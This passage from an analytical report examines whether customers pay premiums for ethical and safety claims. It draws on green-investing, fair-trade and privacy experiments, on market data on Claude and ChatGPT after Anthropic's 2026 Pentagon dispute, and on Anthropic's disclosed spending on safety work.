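Investors also rated how it felt to choose the green fund rather than the ordinary one, on a scale from −10 to 10. The average was 6.1 for the 0.5-tonne fund and 6.5 for the 5-tonne fund, and the difference was again not significant. Investors with stronger positive feelings would pay more per tonne, while those who thought carbon savings were expensive would not. Heeb and colleagues conclude that such investors seek a warm glow rather than a result. This evidence is weaker because people reported their feelings after choosing, and those who had just agreed to a high fee may have talked themselves into feeling good about it.

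Seeing both green funds at once made investors somewhat more sensitive to the difference between them, and they would pay 28% more for the better one. But they seemed to judge each fund relative to the other. They valued the 0.5-tonne fund at €36.89 when it was the greener of the two and €31.09 when it was the less green. If chatbot customers behave the same way, a developer can earn nearly the full premium by being more careful than its competitors, even if the whole industry is careless.

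In an encouraging exception, participants' willingness to pay rose in proportion to an investment's benefit when Jean-François Bonnefon and colleagues expressed that benefit as a sum of money for charity. Heeb and colleagues suggest that people find it easier to compare a donation in euros with a fee in euros than to put a value on a tonne of carbon. Customers might therefore be more sensitive to the size of an AI developer's contribution if it promised to spend $2 of each subscription on outside safety testing than if it promised "more testing". The dollar figure would still measure spending rather than the reduction in risk.

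### Premiums in shops and auctions

The investors knew they were taking part in a study, but ordinary shoppers also pay ethical premiums, though often small ones. *Consumer Demand for Fair Trade*, a 2015 paper by Jens Hainmueller, Michael Hiscox and Sandra Sequeira, describes an experiment in an American grocery chain's stores. Sales of two popular coffees were almost 10% higher with a Fair Trade label than with a placebo label that made no ethical claim. Raising the price of the more expensive labelled coffee by 8% left its sales steady, but raising the price of the cheaper one by 9% cut its sales by 30%.

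The label could therefore support a higher price for one product, but only extra sales at the old price for the other. Raising a chatbot's price from $20 to $24 is a 20% increase, much larger than either increase the coffee drinkers faced.

In *A Greater Price for a Greater Good?* (2010), Daniel Elfenbein and Brian McManus compared eBay auctions of identical products, where some sellers had promised part or all of the price to charity. The charity auctions ended at prices 6% higher on average. Since eBay required a pledge of at least 10%, the average premium covered only part of even the smallest permitted donation, so it didn't meet the earlier funding condition.

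Some of that 6% may not be warm glow. In a later study with Raymond Fisman, Elfenbein and McManus found that charity pledges mainly benefited sellers without a long record on eBay, and that sellers who made many pledges received fewer complaints. Buyers may take a donation as a sign that a seller is honest. A young AI company could gain from safety claims in the same way, even among customers who care only about a reliable product.

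Shoppers' response to the size of a donation depends on who seems to be paying. Müller, Fries and Gedenk found in *How Much to Give?* (2014) that a larger donation made people more likely to choose a brand if the donation cost them nothing, but less likely if they had to give up money for it.

The largest test of whether customers respond to the amount of good done took place at a German online supermarket in February 2020. Rodemeier (2025), in *Willingness to Pay for Carbon Mitigation*, observed about 255,000 customers who didn't know they were in an experiment. At the checkout, most could tick a box to offset the emissions of their delivery. The basic offer was 2.4 kg of carbon dioxide for 24 cents, and 13.5% of buyers took it. When 24 cents offset twice as much carbon, 12.8% took the offer, and when it offset four times as much, 13.3% did, neither of which differs significantly from 13.5%.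 Customers did respond to price, since 15.7% bought the basic offset when it cost 6 cents.

Other customers saw the same larger offsets with a note that the supermarket was paying for the extra carbon. Demand rose to 15.0% for the double offset and 16.4% for the quadruple one. The note added about 2.6 percentage points with these larger offsets, and about 2.4 points when the supermarket used its money to lower the price and the offset stayed at 2.4 kg. Customers seem to have liked sharing the cost with the company, regardless of how much carbon was offset.

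The flat response may not mean that customers were completely indifferent to the size of the offset. They barely rated the larger offsets as more effective, so many may not have noticed the quantity or known what a kilogram of carbon means. Among about 9,100 purchases by returning customers, who could see different offers on different visits, larger offsets raised demand by about 2 points (p = 0.054). Subscribers who see the same safety information every month might also learn to use it. The sums in the experiment were also tiny, and people may think harder about $48 a year than about 24 cents.

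Rodemeier also surveyed customers of the same shop, who said they would pay €238 to offset a tonne. His highest estimate from actual purchases was €16, and without the note about the supermarket's contribution, the estimate was zero. The survey figure is about 15 times the highest purchase estimate, compared with a typical ratio of 1.35 in the review of paid and unpaid answers discussed earlier. If survey answers about public AI safety are inflated to a similar degree, people who say they would pay $4 a month would actually pay about 27 cents.

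### Paying for privacy and security

Experiments on privacy and device security are closer to AI, although the benefit goes mostly to the buyer. *The Effect of Online Privacy Information on Purchasing Behavior*, a 2011 paper by Janice Tsai, Serge Egelman, Lorrie Cranor and Alessandro Acquisti, reports an experiment in which people bought batteries and a sex toy online with their own payment cards. They were given a fixed sum and kept whatever they didn't spend. When the search results showed a privacy rating beside each shop, participants more often chose shops with better ratings and paid about 60 cents extra on purchases of roughly $15.

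That is a premium of about 4% in real money, for a quality the buyers couldn't check. The search engine rated the shops from the privacy policies they had published in machine-readable form. The ratings didn't measure what the shops did with customers' data, so a shop with a false policy would have earned the same 60 cents.

In *Are Consumers Willing to Pay for Security and Privacy of IoT Devices?* (2023), Pardis Emami-Naeini and colleagues studied labels for internet-connected household devices. Their 180 participants, who had a financial reason to answer truthfully, would pay significantly more for devices with better security and privacy. They would pay the largest premium for cloud storage that didn't identify the user, and the smallest for multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password), mainly because they found it inconvenient.

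Multi-factor authentication is one of the most effective defences against stolen passwords, so its low price suggests that buyers pay for the protection they like rather than what works best. An AI developer would face the same problem with a safeguard that occasionally refuses a harmless request.

### Do better labels make buyers more sensitive?

A grade might sway investors when a figure in tonnes doesn't. Dertwinkel-Kalt, Eller and colleagues (2026), in *Financing Climate Protection*, ran a version of the Dutch experiment with 1,219 German investors and added labels showing up to five green leaves. In every group, the stronger fund saved ten times as much carbon as the weaker one. Under a strict standard, the weaker fund got one leaf and the stronger one three. Under a loose standard, they got three and five. Other investors read about the carbon savings only in words.

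The loose standard raised willingness to pay, most clearly for the weaker fund, and made choosing the fund feel better, although the carbon savings were identical. A company that relaxes its own standard can therefore sell more warm glow without doing any more good.

The strict label made investors more sensitive to the difference between the funds. With text alone, 14% would pay more than twice as much for the stronger fund. That share rose to 21% with the strict label and fell to 9% with the loose one. Part of the reason may be the number of leaves, because going from one leaf to three looks like a bigger improvement than going from three to five. Even with the strict label, a third of the investors would pay the same for both funds.

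Dertwinkel-Kalt and colleagues also found that investors responded to the carbon savings as well as the leaves on the label. When two groups saw the same label score for different savings, the group with the larger savings would pay more. The labels may have led some people to look at the numbers by drawing their attention to the climate.

Disclosing more about a claim had less effect in Britain. In *Transparency of carbon-neutral labels*, Ozdemir-Oluk (2026) ran a choice experiment in which 1,339 tea drinkers made hypothetical purchases. A company can call its tea carbon neutral because it has cut its own emissions or because it has paid for offsets elsewhere, such as tree planting. Experts generally consider cuts more reliable. Participants who saw an ordinary carbon-neutral label would pay £0.55 more for a box of tea. Others saw a label stating that the claim was based on 95% offsets,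 or on equal shares of offsets and cuts.

Neither disclosure raised the premium. The 95% label lowered it by an estimated 3 pence, which could be chance, and the 50% label lowered it by 23 pence. The pattern was the same among participants who correctly identified what an offset was. Organic and ethical-trade labels on the same box reduced the value of the carbon-neutral label, and the two together could reduce it to zero. Similarly, a safety badge might earn less on a chatbot that already advertises privacy and low energy use.

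Each of these tea drinkers saw only one kind of carbon-neutral label, so they couldn't tell whether 50% was good or bad. In an earlier German study of coffee, which Ozdemir-Oluk cites, participants saw offsets and emissions cuts as alternatives and would pay 66% more for cuts. In another German experiment, with real incentives and a choice of shipping methods, participants valued the two roughly equally. Comparison can help people use a disclosure, but it doesn't always lead them to share experts' preferences.

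*Consumers' Willingness to Pay for Sustainable Mobile Phones* (Bergener, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) tested a label that lets buyers compare phones by grade. It showed 534 German adults who planned to buy a phone an imaginary eco-score from A in dark green to E in red. Willingness to pay rose with each better grade, and the top two grades were especially popular. No money changed hands, and a premium that rises with the grade need not rise with the environmental benefit. Buyers can't tell from the letters whether the step from C to B required ten times as much work as the step from D to C.

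Evidence from actual sales also supports grades. A study of eight EU countries, which Bergener and colleagues cite, estimated that energy labels raised the market share of efficient fridges and freezers by 15 to 38 percentage points between 2010 and 2017. But an efficient fridge also cuts its owner's electricity bill, so the benefit was partly private. A label's effect also depends on how its scale is maintained. In a German experiment with televisions, the label became less effective when it gained new classes above A.

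### When buyers learn that the good is small

The example at the start of this subject left open whether a buyer who wants a warm glow would keep paying after learning that a claim was empty. The closest available evidence comes from *Beliefs about the climate impact of green investing*, in which Heeb, Kölbel and Weder (2025) asked private investors how much of an average person's carbon footprint a €10,000 investment in a green fund would offset. The investors' median answer was 10%. Academic experts gave a median of 2%, and their most common answer was zero.

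In *Beliefs about the climate impact of green investing*, a randomly chosen group of investors read a summary of the experts' views before saying what they would pay. On average, they went from agreeing that the fund helped the climate to disagreeing. But 55.5% of them preferred the green fund, compared with 61.8% of the other investors. They were willing to pay an average premium of 0.47% of the investment, about three-quarters of the other investors' 0.61%.

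The investors who kept paying may have had reasons other than warm glow. Some may have distrusted the experts, and others may have wanted to avoid profiting from polluting companies whether or not it helped. The experts also weren't accusing anyone of fraud, and fraud might anger customers much more than a disappointing estimate. Still, if a developer lost only 23% of its premium when its safety label was exposed as false, dishonesty would be hard to deter. In the earlier invented example, D would be about $165 million, and the yearly chance of exposure would have to exceed 90% before honest work paid better.

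Information can have more effect when it changes what sellers do. Kohl (2026) studied private funds that invest for social or environmental benefit and found that those that also promised good returns generally met their financial targets but delivered less real impact. Once disclosure was compulsory and regulators enforced it, fund managers were more likely to put impact first, change their portfolios to match, and attract more capital as a result. This is a better outcome than the tea experiment suggests, perhaps because the rules gave investors a standard way to compare funds.

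### Safety for oneself and safety for everyone

Carbon savings are a public good, while a chatbot's safety is partly private. Andersson Järnberg, Andrén and colleagues (2024), in *The value of safety or the value of the good?*, compared the two kinds of benefit directly in a survey of 2,667 Swedes about accidents to cyclists and pedestrians. Participants said what they would pay each month for measures they could buy for themselves, and for similar measures that the government would provide through a tax on everyone. These are the average amounts for halving the risk of an accident:

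| Measure | Bought privately | Provided publicly |
|---|---|---|
| Protection against slipping | 18.41 kronor | 11.81 kronor |
| Better lights | 18.82 kronor | 12.92 kronor |
| Phone app that warns nearby cars | 7.86 kronor | 10.77 kronor |

Ten kronor were worth a little over a dollar at the time. People would pay more for familiar measures when they bought them privately, but more for the app when it was public. Andersson Järnberg and colleagues suggest that people trusted an app from the authorities more than one from a company. More than half of the participants would pay nothing for the private app. The difference between the two apps disappeared when the researchers left out people who seemed to have answered zero in protest, for example against high taxes.

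The survey also varied the size of the risk reduction. Half of the participants read that the measures would cut the risk by 10%, and the other half read that they would cut it by 50%, with an explanation of how many accidents this would prevent in a city of 10,000 people. The two groups were willing to pay practically the same. Since the test pooled private and public measures, it can't show whether people were equally insensitive to the size of the reduction in both cases. But it suggests that scope insensitivity isn't confined to charity, and that people may value the kind of protection more than the amount.

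For AI, the results suggest that customers would pay more for safety measures they recognise. A developer might earn more from a visible privacy setting than from a new monitoring system that prevents five times as much harm. But the public version of the Swedish measures is an imperfect match for an AI subscription, because a tax makes everyone contribute, while a subscriber who pays extra for public safety knows that most other users won't.

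### From carbon and coffee to AI risk

The Dutch results give a rough idea of how much safety work a profit-seeking developer would do if its customers resembled those investors. Suppose the premium is proportional to sᵏ, where s is spending on safety. If k is 1, spending ten times as much earns ten times the premium, and if k is 0, the premium doesn't change. The investors' answers imply a k of about 0.06 when they saw one green fund and 0.11 when they compared two. In the earlier model, an honest company maximizes its profit by spending a share k of its premium revenue on safety, or 6 to 11 cents of each extra dollar customers pay. This assumes that the benefit is proportional to the spending and that no standard requires the company to do more.

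AI customers would probably be less sensitive than the investors to the amount of good done. The investors knew exactly how many tonnes each fund would save, could convert that figure into trees and flights, and had good reason to believe it. Chatbot subscribers lack these advantages. Even an accurate estimate of catastrophic AI risk would be a small probability of something that has never happened, and the Swedish survey suggests that people struggle to price ordinary accidents.

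AI safety also has no agreed unit, like a kilogram of carbon or the price a coffee farmer receives, that a certifier could turn into a grade. A developer can count the hours its testers worked and the days it delayed a release, but these figures measure time spent, and a thousand hours of poor tests may reduce risk less than ten hours of good ones. A grade based on such figures would reward companies for spending time, and they would have a reason to spend it on whatever raised the grade most.

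Some parts of AI safety are easier to measure than others. Independent testers could compare how often chatbots give dangerous medical advice, or check whether developers store conversations for longer than their policies allow. Those qualities suit an A-to-E label, and there are few enough leading developers for customers to compare all the grades side by side. Evidence from phones and funds suggests customers would pay somewhat more for better grades, provided the standard was strict. Separate grades would be more useful than a single one for "safety", because a developer could earn the premium on privacy and medical accuracy while doing nothing about catastrophic risk.

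## Observed behaviour: how AI customers reacted in 2026 when companies took different stands

No developer has yet sold a chatbot with an A-to-E safety grade, so nobody knows how customers would respond to one. But in February 2026 two leading developers publicly took different positions on military uses of AI, and analysts could track how their customers reacted. Downloads and card payments record what people actually did, so they avoid hypothetical bias. It is still hard to tell what caused the changes, because Claude was already growing quickly and several other things happened at about the same time.

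### The dispute and its first few days

Anthropic had a contract with the US Department of Defense. *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth insisted the military be free to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", which could include surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. On Friday 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to phase out the company's technology, and Hegseth called it a "supply-chain risk", a label usually reserved for firms with ties to foreign adversaries. Hours later OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, announced its own Pentagon deal, worth up to $200 million.

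Calls to cancel ChatGPT spread online over the weekend. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* reported that one Reddit post drew 30,000 upvotes, and that the operator of the Instagram account "quitGPT" said it had gained about 10,000 followers. Neither figure measures how many people stopped using ChatGPT.

The market-research firm Sensor Tower estimated what happened to the apps. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, gives these changes from one day to the next in the United States:

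| Measure | Friday 27 February | Saturday 28 February |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT uninstalls | Not given | +295% |
| ChatGPT downloads | +14% | −13% |
| Claude downloads | +37% | +51% |
| Claude subscription revenue in the app | +28% | +25% |

Claude's daily downloads about doubled in two days, rising by 37% and then 51%, and its daily revenue from the app rose by 60%. On Saturday it reached first place in Apple's US App Store. On Monday 2 March, for the first time, more Americans downloaded Claude than ChatGPT.

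The best-known figure, a 295% increase, means that nearly four times as many people removed ChatGPT on Saturday as on Friday. Sensor Tower published no counts, so the number could be small compared with ChatGPT's audience. Removing an app also takes only a few seconds and doesn't cancel a subscription. ChatGPT's daily US users fell 13% on Saturday and another 5% on Sunday. That left them only 2% below the previous week's level, so much of the drop was probably the usual weekend lull.

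The percentages are also hard to compare because the two companies differ so much in size. ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times as large as Claude's. If 1% of ChatGPT's users had moved to Claude, Claude's audience would have grown by 60%, while OpenAI might hardly have noticed the loss.

### How much of the change lasted

Indagari, a firm that analyses the card payments of about 28 million US consumers, found that Claude's paying customers and revenue had grown by roughly 75% since January. The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026) reported that the gains continued after a spike in March. InternetUA's *Ринкові тенденції. Claude нарощує кількість платних користувачів і скорочує відставання від ChatGPT* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the same data, adds that both rose every month until the data ended on 10 May.

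Revenue from phone apps grew much faster. 凤凰网's *Claude移动端7月收入9720万美元，同比增幅近1200%* (2026) reports estimates that the app-data firm AppMagic gave the news outlet Benzinga. They show Claude's mobile revenue rising from $7.5 million in January to $97.2 million in July, a 13-fold increase. AppMagic counts only payments made through the Apple and Google stores, so a customer who switches from paying on Claude's website to paying in the app raises its figure without spending more. Upgrades to more expensive plans raise it too. Indagari's 75% is the better guide to the number of people who chose to pay for Claude.

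The share of new visitors to Claude's website who were still using it six months later also rose, from 25% to 45%, according to *Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds* (Rijo, 2026). The web-traffic firm Similarweb had data only to August 2026, so its six-month figures can include people who arrived in February but almost nobody who arrived in March. They can't show whether most people who came because of the dispute stayed. Monthly visits rose from 203 million in January to 824 million in April, then levelled off at around 950 million from May.

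ChatGPT also kept growing. Its apps passed a billion monthly users in May, 62% more than a year before, according to TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026). AppMagic estimates that its mobile revenue rose 28% between January and July, to $312.2 million. *最新 AI 品牌數據報告* (Cho, 2026) reports figures to August from the investment firm a16z and the data firm YipitData, in which ChatGPT still ranked first among paying US users and Claude was strong in the more expensive plans.

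The challenger gained a great deal, and the market leader had little detectable loss. In terms of the earlier model, a popular stand can bring in a lot of new revenue, but there is no sign here that customers impose a large D, the cost of being found out. This isn't a direct test of D, since nobody had caught OpenAI making a false safety claim.

### Did the dispute speed up ChatGPT's decline?

ChatGPT had been losing market share for more than a year before the dispute. *ChatGPT's market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap* (Nolan, 2026) reported that ChatGPT's share of the app market fell from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% a year later. Monthly estimates from the app-data firm Apptopia show how market share changed next, measured as each app's share of the people in the United States using a chatbot app on a given day.

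| Month in 2026 | Claude | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| January | 1.5% | 45.3% |
| February | Nearly 4% | 42% |
| March | 10% | Below 40% |
| April | 13.1% | 38.1% |

The February figures come from Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), the March figures from Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT loses ground as rivals gain share in U.S. chatbot market* (2026), and the January and April figures from Apptopia's May brief.

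ChatGPT's share was 57% in August 2025 and fell 15 percentage points in the six months to February, or 2.5 a month. It fell another 3.9 points from February to April, or about 2 a month. If the dispute had driven large numbers of people away for good, the decline should have sped up, but it slowed slightly.

The dispute may still have had an effect. Google's Gemini took much of the share that ChatGPT lost before February, then stayed at about 25%, so ChatGPT's decline might have stopped without the dispute.

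Many people also seem to have added Claude without giving up ChatGPT. Apptopia's June brief estimates that 65.8% of Claude's mobile users also used ChatGPT in May, up from 58.3% in January, and concludes that Claude was "not stealing consumers" from ChatGPT. But Apptopia's July brief found that ChatGPT users who downloaded Claude spent 13.5% less time in ChatGPT over the next 30 days. In the other three app pairings it examined, people who tried a new app then spent more time in the old one.

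### Other reasons for Claude's growth

Claude's growth began before the dispute and has at least four possible causes besides ethics, but some observers give ethics much of the credit. The Next Web's *Claude earns more revenue per user than ChatGPT, Sensor Tower finds* takes the uninstalls as a sign that users consider a company's values as well as its features.

One is the Super Bowl advertising that Anthropic ran in early February, which mocked OpenAI for putting ads in ChatGPT. Quiroz-Gutierrez writes that Claude was 42nd in the App Store before the advertisements appeared and in the top 10 afterwards. On that account, most of the climb came before the dispute. But in Lee's figures, Claude was more than 20 places below the top on 22 February, which suggests a later jump.

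Apptopia attributed Claude's success in February largely to a better product and app promotion campaigns. It published its brief too early to assess the much larger gain in March. Similarweb found that paid links brought in less than 0.5% of visits to Claude's website, so online advertising is unlikely to explain the site's growth. Television advertising may still have had an effect, since someone who sees a commercial and types in the address counts as a direct visitor.

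Claude was also improving as a product. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Is Making Claude Chatbot More Appealing to Consumers* (2026) reports that since late 2025 Anthropic had assigned staff to improve answers on everyday subjects such as health, travel and recipes. The company also sold Claude Code, a tool that writes software. In Zou's survey, Claude was the main assistant for 33% of people's coding tasks but for only 7% of users overall. Around the time of the dispute, Anthropic made switching easier by letting new customers import what another chatbot had stored about them.

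The higher average spending on Claude probably reflects heavy use more than a premium for safety. Frommer's *Claude is getting consumers to spend real money on AI* uses card data from the firm Consumer Edge, which show spending on Claude turning upward around the end of 2025. In March 2026 the average paying customer spent $63 on Claude and $22 on ChatGPT. Anthropic's basic plan cost $20, and someone who wants to support a responsible company can do so by buying that plan. The $100 and $200 plans offer more use of the same product, so their buyers probably have a lot of work for it to do. If the dispute led customers to pay for safety, it did so mainly through extra sales at an ordinary price.

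Warm glow probably plays a smaller part in business customers' choices, which makes them a useful comparison. The payments company Ramp tracks more than 50,000 US businesses. MEXC's *Claude edges out ChatGPT as more companies pick Anthropic* (2026) reports that in April the share of these businesses paying for Anthropic's products rose 3.8 percentage points to 34.4%, while OpenAI's share fell 2.9 points to 32.3%. Military contractors had a reason to avoid Anthropic after the government's order, so the rise suggests many firms preferred the product. Some managers may also have admired the refusal.

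Finally, the dispute gave Claude free publicity. People who had never heard of it saw it on the news for days, and some would have tried it out of curiosity, whatever they thought about autonomous weapons. EMARKETER's *Claude's paid subscriber surge reveals competitive shift in consumer AI* cites new products and viral marketing alongside the dispute. It puts the steepest rise in subscribers between late January and the end of February, a period that included the advertisements and the early coverage of the dispute.

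A second clash with the government offers a rough test of the publicity explanation. In June, officials ordered Anthropic to shut down its two most powerful models over a disputed jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's safeguards). This time the dispute was about a reported weakness in the company's safety work, not a refusal on principle. According to The Next Web, the clash had, if anything, helped adoption so far. Claude's mobile revenue rose 8.8% in July, although downloads fell 3.5%. Users didn't visibly punish the company for a possible safety failure, perhaps because they saw the order as more retaliation or didn't follow the details.

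### How large and lasting are such reactions usually?

The best evidence on how consumers react when companies take stands comes from *Consuming Values* (Conway and Boxell, 2026). It examines 116 occasions when a company took a controversial position on a social issue, using records from a payment card company that covers about 20% of US consumption. It estimates what each company's sales would have been without the stance by combining the company's own past sales with those of thousands of other firms.

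They also needed to know which customers agreed with each stance. They inferred this from donations that more than 30 million cardholders had made to political committees, charities or other non-profits. After a company took a widely known stance, donors who agreed with it spent 19% more there over the next month, and those who opposed it spent 12% less. Both effects faded but were still present a year later.

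The overall result depends on the mix of customers. Suppose 60% of a company's sales come from people who react like the supportive donors and 40% from people who react like the opposed ones. Its revenue changes by

0.6 × 19% − 0.4 × 12% = +6.6%.

If the proportions are reversed, the gain is only 0.4%. Most real customers have weaker views than donors do, and many never hear about the stance. Conway and Boxell estimate that revenue rose by 3% in the month after a stance that a quarter of consumers had heard about. That level of awareness would make it the fourth best known of the 116. After that month, the gains were too small to distinguish from chance.

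Studies of single companies vary more. Conway and Boxell cite research showing that Walmart's stand for tighter gun control reduced visits to its stores overall, while a stand by the food company Goya increased its sales. The Goya paper, *Spilling the Beans on Political Consumerism* (2023) by Jūra Liaukonytė, Anna Tuchman and Xinrong Zhu, found that sales rose by 22% after the chief executive praised President Trump, but the whole gain disappeared within three weeks.

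Claude's 75% growth is far above any of these figures. Even if all its customers had reacted like the most supportive donors, the 19% increase would account for only a quarter of that growth. But Conway and Boxell's percentages describe established companies, and Claude started small. In March, OpenAI had around five times as many paying accounts as Anthropic, so if 4% of OpenAI's customers had switched to Claude, Anthropic's base would have grown by 20%. The dispute could therefore still have brought Claude a large part of its new customers. The research does suggest that OpenAI was unlikely to suffer a large, lasting loss, which matches what happened.

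Analysts can easily mistake an existing trend for a political reaction, as research on an older boycott shows. When France opposed the invasion of Iraq in 2003, many Americans said they would stop buying French wine. Larry Chavis and Phillip Leslie estimated in *Consumer Boycotts* (2009) that the boycott reduced sales by 26% at its peak and by 13% over six months. In *French Wine and the U.S. Boycott of 2003* (2007), Orley Ashenfelter, Stephen Ciccarella and Howard Shatz found no effect once they accounted for French wine's already declining US sales and the usual drop after the holidays. Analysts could make the same mistake with ChatGPT's falling share.

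### A comparison that would isolate the ethical part

Conway and Boxell's method could separate the effect of the refusal from most of the other causes. A researcher with card data would divide consumers into those likely to agree with Anthropic's position and those likely to oppose it. Let A₀ and A₁ be the share of the first group paying for Claude before and after 27 February, and O₀ and O₁ the same shares for the second group. The estimate is

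(A₁ − A₀) − (O₁ − O₀).

Suppose the share of people paying rises from 2% to 5% among those who agree with the company's stand and from 2% to 4% among those who don't. A better model or a funny advertisement should attract both groups, and could explain the 2-point rise they share. The remaining point would be the effect of the stand. This assumes that without the dispute the share paying would have risen equally in both groups, which the researcher could check by comparing their growth in earlier months. The researcher would also have to adjust for any difference in the groups' interest in coding tools.

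Supporters may have read more about the dispute, so publicity could explain some of the difference between them and other people. The researcher could repeat the calculation using only people who had paid for Claude before February and then stopped. The news didn't introduce them to the product, so if supporters came back at a higher rate than others, that would be better evidence of an ethical motive.

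Even this estimate would mix several motives. Trump called Anthropic a "Radical Left AI company", and some people who left ChatGPT cited the $25 million that OpenAI's president had donated to a pro-Trump campaign group. A customer who switched for that reason was taking a side in American politics and may have had no view on AI safety. No published study has separated political motives from concern about safety. To do so, researchers would need to know what people thought about AI risk before the dispute, then compare people with the same party loyalty but different levels of concern.

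### Does trust bring customers, or does use bring trust?

Four months after the dispute, Zou surveyed AI users about which companies they trusted most. Among people who had used both products being compared, or felt able to rank them anyway, 59% placed Claude above ChatGPT and 66% placed it above Gemini. Answers differed greatly between people who used Claude and those who had only heard of it.

| Assistant | In the top three for trust, among people who know it but don't use it | Among its users |
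|---|---|---|
| Claude | 41% | 76% |
| ChatGPT | 54% | 78% |

Zou concludes that newer companies earn trust through use. People try Claude, find that it works well and come to trust its maker. On this reading, a good product builds trust more than a reputation for responsibility does.

Alternatively, people who already trusted Anthropic may have been more likely to try Claude. About 79% of the AI users in the survey had heard of Claude, and 34% had used it in the past month. Combined with the trust figures, these shares imply that roughly 56% of those who had heard of Claude ranked it in their top three. Even if using Claude had no effect on trust, the gap between 41% and 76% would still appear as long as 58% of the people who trusted Claude used it, compared with 23% of those who didn't. Such a difference is plausible, especially after a month of news about the company's principles. Both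 explanations could be partly true, and the survey can't separate them.

Non-users' answers are better evidence of the refusal's effect, because people who don't use Claude know it mainly from news, advertising and friends. The refusal didn't make Anthropic the most trusted name among them. Only 41% ranked Claude in their top three, compared with 54% for ChatGPT and 60% for Gemini among those products' non-users. Familiar names have an advantage in such rankings, and Claude's figure might have been lower in January.

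### What did customers reward?

A refusal that loses a company a contract is much better evidence of its intentions than a badge that any company can display cheaply. Anthropic gave up work worth up to $200 million, and the government's response threatened its business with other military contractors. Newspapers could confirm both facts. A company that cared only about revenue might well have signed.

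A refusal like this may be a weaker signal next time. By July, Claude's mobile apps were taking in about $90 million a month more than in January. If even half of that increase had come from the refusal, the company would have earned back the value of the contract within five months, before app-store fees and the cost of running the models. Nobody could have counted on this in February, but every developer has now seen it, and one that cares only about profit could refuse a contract in the hope of similar publicity.

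The refusal also concerned who may use Claude and for what. Customers couldn't learn from it how thoroughly Anthropic tests its models, how often they fail or how well the company protects them from theft. Amodei's one argument about reliability was that current systems aren't dependable enough to run autonomous weapons. Missy Cummings, a former Navy pilot who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, agreed about the weapons. But in the Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation but raises questions about AI readiness*, she said Amodei "caused this mess" and blamed Anthropic for exaggerating what its models could do.

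Most customers also probably did not compare the two companies' terms. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said its agreement contained the same core limits that Anthropic had wanted, including a ban on domestic mass surveillance and human responsibility for the use of force. Axios reported that the Pentagon had accepted limits similar to Anthropic's. If the terms were equivalent, someone who cared only about how the military would use AI had little reason to switch.

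The two companies' limits may have differed in wording or enforcement. Altman later promised extra safeguards against surveillance of Americans, but TechSpot's reporter thought they still left obvious loopholes. Customers may also have been judging OpenAI's conduct. It signed its deal within hours of its rival's punishment, and Altman admitted that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

Other cases suggest that customers responded more to the story around a company's decision than to the policy itself. OpenAI and Google were among several developers that signed Pentagon deals in 2026, but Apptopia's figures to May show Gemini as the only major chatbot app besides Claude whose daily US users increased every month. Reports that the National Security Agency was using an Anthropic model for offensive hacking also had no visible effect on Claude's growth. Neither case involved a dramatic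 refusal for users to admire or an obvious rival for them to switch to.

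## Company records: does the money reach safety work, and do the claims hold up?

Claude gained customers after Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, and some of the new customers probably thought they were paying for safer AI. To check whether they were, an outsider would have to trace subscription revenue to the safety budget, then find out what the budget achieved. Company records make some of this possible, mostly for Anthropic, which published detailed accounts in October 2026.

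### Where Anthropic's money goes

Anthropic's operating expenses for the first half of 2026 came to about $17 billion, slightly more than its revenue of $16.3 billion. Franzen gives the largest items from the filing, which leave about $1.7 billion for everything else:

| Expense, January to June 2026 | Amount | Share (rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| Computing and infrastructure | $8.95bn | 53% |
| Sales, marketing and partnerships | $3.17bn | 19% |
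| Personnel | $3.15bn | 19% |
| Everything else | $1.7bn | 10% |

These categories group Anthropic's spending by what it bought rather than by purpose, so nobody can work out a safety budget from them. A safety researcher's salary presumably falls under personnel, and the chips that run a safety test under computing. The company also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion, but Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, attributes $72.4 billion of it to an accounting charge for notes that had risen in value.

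PitchBook (2026), a financial-data firm, estimated in June that businesses provided about 80% of the revenue, which would mean households paid about $3.3 billion. If, purely for illustration, a tenth of that was a safety premium, the premium would come to about $330 million, or 2% of total revenue.

That would be a useful sum for a safety team, but Anthropic could easily have found it elsewhere. Mowshowitz's close reading of the company's filing, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), notes that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. The funding condition from the earlier model still matters because it concerns whether safety work pays for itself, but a company with that much money doesn't need a premium to afford more testing. If it tests too little, the likelier reasons are that testing takes time, uses scarce chips and staff, or delays a product.

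Other developers' accounts are no more helpful. Meta and Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, each report research and development spending for the whole group, which does far more than build AI models. No comparable figure for safety spending is known for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Outsiders therefore cannot trace the extra money customers pay for safety to spending on safety work.

### One week of computing power

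Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* is the nearest thing to a safety budget. The September 2026 post covers how much of the company's research AI does, how well people oversee it, and where the computing power goes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, safety work used about 6% of the computing power the company devoted to AI research and development between 13 and 20 July. Research carried out by AI used about 12%. These shares may overlap, since AI agents can do safety research.

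If that week was typical and Anthropic had spent its entire $8.95 billion computing bill on research, safety work would have used about $540 million of it in six months. That is a rough upper limit, because much of the bill paid for running Claude for customers. If research took half the bill, safety work would have used about $270 million, less than a tenth of what the company spent on sales, marketing and partnerships.

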